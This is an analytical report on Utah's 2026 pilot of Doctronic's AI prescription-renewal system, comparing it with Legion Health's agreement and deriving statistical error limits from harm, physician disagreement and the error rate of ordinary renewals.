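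All these calculations assume that reviewers recognise every error, which they don't. The PCAOB warns that an auditor can examine every document and still overlook a false entry. If reviewers notice 60% of an AI system's errors and find none in 59 cases, the result supports a limit of about 8%, not 5%. The hospital needs 99 cases with no errors found to support a limit of 5%. Reviewers should judge each case before they see the AI's answer, to reduce over-reliance on it.

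A hospital can measure how much its reviewers miss by planting known errors in the sample. If reviewers find 30 of 50 planted errors, they catch about 60%, and staff can adjust the bound to account for missed errors. The planted errors should include plausible ones and omissions, since these are the easiest to miss.

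## The Utah prescription-renewal pilot compared with derived limits

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions. Doctors check every decision at first, and later only a sample. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors. The original terms contain no error limit. The state has published those terms and some of the results, so we can work out what a derived limit might have been and whether it would have made a difference.

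### The terms

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lets Doctronic's AI renew a licensed clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a drug or change a dose. The list of about 190 permitted drugs ranges from allergy tablets to the blood thinner apixaban and excludes all controlled substances.

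A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks this against a national record of dispensed prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or escalates the case to a doctor. The agreement sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
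2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic must report "physician concordance", the share of decisions on which the reviewing doctor agrees with the AI. The pilot agreement calls this a benchmark but sets no minimum for it.

Sources differ on whether the 250 in the first phase refers to patients or filled prescriptions. It refers to patients in the agreement and in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), but according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot would originally have advanced after 250 filled prescriptions in total. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group and with the Office's approval. The Office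 also removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list.

### The 99.2% match

Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Both of the company's chief executives co-wrote the study. Four mismatches in 500 would put the upper confidence bound on the mismatch rate at about 1.8%. But the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases. The diagnoses differed in about 95 visits, and the treatment plans still matched in at least 91 of those. Perhaps many minor illnesses call for the same treatment, or the researchers counted loosely similar plans as matches.

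The study tested decisions about new illnesses in urgent care, which is a different task from renewing prescriptions. A doctor who renews a prescription has to notice the occasional patient who should no longer take a drug that still suits most of the people on it. A program that renewed every prescription would agree with doctors most of the time but miss all of these patients.

### Legion Health's pass marks

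Utah made a later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines, and this one does have pass marks. The table uses the summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy:

| | Doctronic (original terms) | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | About 190, for conditions from asthma to high blood pressure | Maintenance psychiatric drugs, without benzodiazepines or antipsychotics |
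| Review before issue | 250 patients, no pass mark | 250 requests, over 98% agreement |
| Review afterwards | 1,000 patients, no pass mark | 1,000 requests, over 99% agreement |
| Later | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random monthly sample |

Legion's AI must also hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

To get more than 98% agreement on 250 requests, Legion's AI can have at most four disagreements. With four, the upper bound on its true disagreement rate would be about 3.6%, so passing would not show that the rate is below 2%. On the next 1,000 requests it can have at most nine disagreements, for an upper bound of about 1.6%. Good systems could also fail these tests. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 1% would pass the first stage 89% of the time but the second only 46% of the time.

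The summary gives no reasons for 98% or 99%, and they look like round numbers. They are still better than having no pass mark, because the company and the public know in advance what counts as failure.

### The first results

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians thought 69% of these escalations were appropriate and 31% were overly cautious.

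Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages give:

| | Physician would renew | Physician wanted a closer look | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalated | 87 | 193 | 280 |

The AI agreed with the physician on about 85% of all requests, while a program that renewed everything would have agreed on about 74%. Of the 258 requests that physicians thought needed a closer look, the AI flagged 193, a sensitivity of 75%. The headline figure of 91% doesn't show this because most requests are straightforward.

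A second physician then reviewed the disputed renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. By that count, the AI missed only about 22 requests in 1,000, and its sensitivity rises to 90%. But the reports mention no second review of the renewals that the first physician had accepted. If there was none, the second review could only raise the agreement figure, because it could remove objections but not add them.

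Neither news report gives the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent review.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that Doctronic had graded the severity of its disagreements with physicians on a published risk scale, and that all of them fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who deliberately tried to mislead the system found possible weaknesses, though the Office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

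### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the message from the state was "Yes this is going on. And no, you don’t have a say in it." The members argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that those who keep refilling without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

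The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) stated that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician was still checking every renewal, and that the pilot therefore already met the standard of care. Officials invited the board to examine the concordance rates.

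This reply is fair for the first phase but doesn't address the later ones, in which a renewal reaches the pharmacy before any doctor sees it. Even in the first phase, safety depends on how many bad renewals the physicians catch. They objected to 9% of the renewals, but they judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily overlook a question it had failed to ask.

Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the board unanimously ratified its letter in May. At the same meeting, Smith pointed out that patients may leave out part of their medical history, on purpose or not. In June the American College of Physicians wrote to the board that concordance rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use. The board and the Office have since set up a joint working group.

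Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, although Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Its original term ended in October 2026, and the Office had said that any extension would require a new decision. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reports that the state approved three more AI health pilots that month, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review.

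### A limit based on harm

To derive a limit from outcomes, the state would have to compare two harms. The AI may renew a drug that a doctor with the full record would have stopped or changed (a wrong renewal). Without the AI, some patients may run out of a drug they need (a lapse). If total harm must not increase, the expected-harm formula gives, per 1,000 requests:

**allowable wrong renewals = wrong renewals in ordinary care + lapses prevented ÷ harm ratio**

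The harm ratio is the number of lapses that are as bad as one wrong renewal. Every figure in the next table is an assumption, including 10 wrong renewals per 1,000 in ordinary care:

| One wrong renewal is as bad as | Limit if the AI prevents 50 lapses | Limit if the AI prevents 5 lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 lapse | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| 5 lapses | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 50 lapses | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The limit is close to the error rate of ordinary care unless the AI prevents many lapses and wrong renewals are fairly mild. The ordinary rate is therefore the most important number to find out, even for a limit based on harm.

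Published figures don't supply the remaining values in the formula. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle of Doctronic attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. But people also skip medicines because they forget or dislike the side effects, and we can't calculate the harm of one lapse from annual deaths without knowing the number of lapses. About three months into the pilot, the Office said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

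Some of these lapses might not happen even without the AI. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. If a patient would have received such a refill, the AI makes renewal more convenient but doesn't prevent a lapse, so the state should not count that renewal as a benefit when it sets the limit.

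The harm ratio also varies by drug. Wrongly renewing apixaban can cause serious bleeding, but a patient who runs out may have a stroke, so the two harms may be of similar size. A patient who runs out of prescription ibuprofen can usually buy a painkiller at the pharmacy, while renewing it for someone who has just started apixaban could cause bleeding. The formula might therefore give ibuprofen the stricter limit, although apixaban sounds like the more dangerous drug.

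In its memorandum, the Office proposed extra safeguards for apixaban and two similar drugs. The AI would ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned operations before every refill, and a physician would see the patient after about 90 days and then twice a year. These safeguards are sensible, but a patient who can't get an appointment may have a lapse in treatment, and the same calculation should include that risk.

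Harm also affects how often the AI should escalate. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found 31% of escalations overly cautious. If missing a patient who needs a doctor is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary escalation, then by the threshold formula the AI should escalate whenever the chance that the patient needs a doctor exceeds about 5%. Physicians agreed with 69% of its escalations, far above 5%. That average doesn't show how the borderline cases turned out, but it suggests that the AI may be escalating too little. The Office seems right to have called overcaution welcome and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

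### A limit based on disagreement between physicians

The state could instead have required the AI to disagree with physicians about as rarely as physicians disagree with one another. Setting that limit would require a study in which two physicians review the same requests without seeing the AI's recommendation or each other's answer. No such study of the pilot has appeared, but the published figures allow a rough estimate.

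The first physician objected to 9 of every 100 renewals that the AI recommended, and the second physician accepted about 6 of those 9. If both physicians are equally strict, the second would also have objected to about 6 of the 91 that the first accepted. The physicians would then disagree with each other on about 12 renewals in 100, more than the 9 on which the AI and the first physician disagreed. This fits the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, which reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other but gives no figures.

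With a margin of 5 percentage points, the AI could have disagreed with a physician on up to 17 of these 100 renewals and still passed. It disagreed on 9, which would be well within the limit if the sample were large enough.

The estimate is fragile, though. The first physician had seen the AI's recommendation, and people tend to agree with a recommendation they have seen. The second may have known that a colleague had objected. The estimate also covers only requests that the AI classified as suitable for renewal, whereas the interchangeability test would have to include the escalated ones.

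The estimate also casts doubt on Legion's pass marks. If two physicians agree on only 88 renewals in 100, a physician in the AI's place would fail a 98% requirement. Psychiatric renewals may be easier to agree on, especially after the AI has escalated patients with worrying symptoms. If they aren't, an AI could probably reach 98% only if reviewers deferred to it. A pass mark for concordance gives a company a reason to prefer reviewers who seldom object, which is a good reason to have someone outside the company choose them.

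Most of the 9% were requests for more information, and no published figure shows how many of those patients should have stopped or changed their drug. It could be none or nearly all. A limit based on disagreement would be the same either way, because it depends only on how often doctors disagree. This is its main weakness here, since two doctors who both overlook a failing kidney count as agreeing.

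### A limit based on ordinary renewals

The third possibility is to require the AI to make no more mistakes than existing services do. According to the Office's memorandum, a doctor covering for a colleague often goes through a queue of refill requests with limited attention to each patient's recent test results, and telehealth companies often renew prescriptions for people whose earlier records they usually don't have. The Office concludes that requiring Doctronic to obtain a full medical record would hold it to a standard that several conventional services do not meet.

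That is a state-of-the-art argument, but it concerns the information available, not the errors made. Two services can look at the same record and make very different numbers of mistakes. The memorandum gives no error rate for ordinary renewals, and the Office acknowledges that national data on how closely doctors review them are limited. The Office also concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient, that an emergency doctor can examine the patient, and that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats.

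The board and the Office use different benchmarks. The board describes what a doctor should do before renewing a prescription, and the Office describes what often happens. Both descriptions may be accurate. The AI has to match a careful professional if a patient's own doctor checks their blood tests before every renewal. But the Office cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. For those adults, the alternative to the AI may be a telehealth company or no renewal at all.

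As a compromise, the Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth visit, and ask those who declined why. This could reduce errors, but it would not reveal how many there were to begin with.

Measuring the ordinary error rate would be fairly cheap. Doctors with access to full records could judge 1,000 ordinary renewals from Utah clinics and telehealth companies, mixed with renewals by the AI, without knowing which were which. If they judged 20 of the ordinary renewals to be wrong, the estimated error rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2% to 3.1%.

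A 2% limit would then allow at most one wrong renewal in a test of 250, because two would put the upper bound above 2%. This is stricter than Legion's allowance of four disagreements, but it counts only wrong renewals. A doctor's request for another blood test would count as an error only if the result showed that the renewal was wrong.

### What 250 cases can show

If physicians reviewed 250 independent renewals and found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 1.2%. That would meet a 2% limit and be useful evidence for the sample's mixture of drugs as a whole. If the reviewers noticed only 60% of errors, the upper bound would rise to about 2%.

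It would reveal much less about individual drugs. Spread over about 190 medicines, 250 renewals average fewer than 1.5 per medicine. If 25 of them were for blood thinners, a perfect record on those 25 would be compatible with an error rate of up to 11%. The new rule of 250 for each group is an improvement because a perfect record would bring that bound down to 1.2% in every group.

How the state draws the groups still matters. The agreement's drug list puts apixaban in the same class as aspirin. If the groups follow those classes, most of the 250 could be aspirin renewals, and the group could advance with little evidence about apixaban, the riskier drug.

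Counting prescriptions instead of patients also weakens the evidence slightly. Pavelle says many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. If each patient renews two, 250 prescriptions come from only 125 people, and an omission in one person's medical history could affect both renewals. The renewals would not be fully independent, so the true bound would be somewhat higher than 1.2%.

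250 clean cases also can't rule out a rare but disastrous error. If the AI overlooked a fatal drug interaction in one renewal out of 5,000, the test would have a 95% chance of including no such case. Testers would have to write cases with dangerous interactions and see whether the AI escalated them. And if Doctronic tunes the system to approve more renewals after the test, the 250 cases will have tested only the old version.

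The actual results included some objections, but the reports give no number. Suppose the results covered 250 recommended renewals and both physicians objected to eight, or about 3%. The upper bound on the error rate would be almost 6% if all eight were errors and 1.2% if none were. Without a definition of an error, the same data could support either figure.

The second phase would provide stronger evidence. A thousand reviews without an error would lower the bound to 0.3%. (Fierce Healthcare describes this phase as a 10% sample, but the signed agreement requires review of every decision.) The monthly sampling afterwards would provide much weaker evidence. If the AI renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month, doctors would check 50 to 100 of them, and a month without errors would give a bound of 3% to 6%.

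### What a derived limit would have changed

If the state had derived a limit before launch, the agreement would have had to define a wrong renewal and set a maximum for such errors. That definition would have settled whether the 9% of renewals on which physicians wanted more information counted as errors, and nobody could have changed it after seeing the results. Instead, the Office can wait until it has seen the results to decide whether 91%, or 97% after a second opinion, is good enough.

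Under the stricter approach the Office now describes for clinical pilots in general, a tool ordinarily has to meet a numerical agreement rate and can't advance if it misses a benchmark. Doctronic's 91% would fail Legion's 98% requirement, and so would 97%. This doesn't prove that Doctronic's system is worse, because it covers a wider variety of drugs and the reviewers may have counted disagreements differently. But it is hard to see why Legion should need 98% while Doctronic has no stated minimum.

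A limit based on harm would also have made the state sort the drugs from the start by how serious a mistake would be. The state eventually did much of this, after members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular medicines. If it had asked those boards earlier how bad each kind of error would be, it might have avoided part of the dispute, though probably not the disagreement over whether AI should renew prescriptions on its own.

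On the other hand, the derivations need numbers that nobody had in January 2026. If a state had insisted on a complete derivation first, patients without a doctor might have waited years. The phased approach can start without those numbers and helps collect some of them. It also limits the damage if the AI is worse than expected. If 5% of its renewals were wrong, 1,000 renewals in the second phase would include about 50 wrong ones, and a physician would review each soon after it went out. An unrestricted launch with 100,000 renewals would produce 5,000 wrong ones, and doctors would not review most of them.

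The phases also let the state revise the pilot's terms. Within months it removed two drugs and replaced a single count of 250 with a count for each group of drugs, and it kept the AI under full review for longer than the company had hoped. A fixed limit would not have prompted any of these changes by itself. The state most needs a fixed limit when deciding whether a group of drugs can leave the first phase, because after that, the AI's mistakes can reach patients before a doctor sees them.
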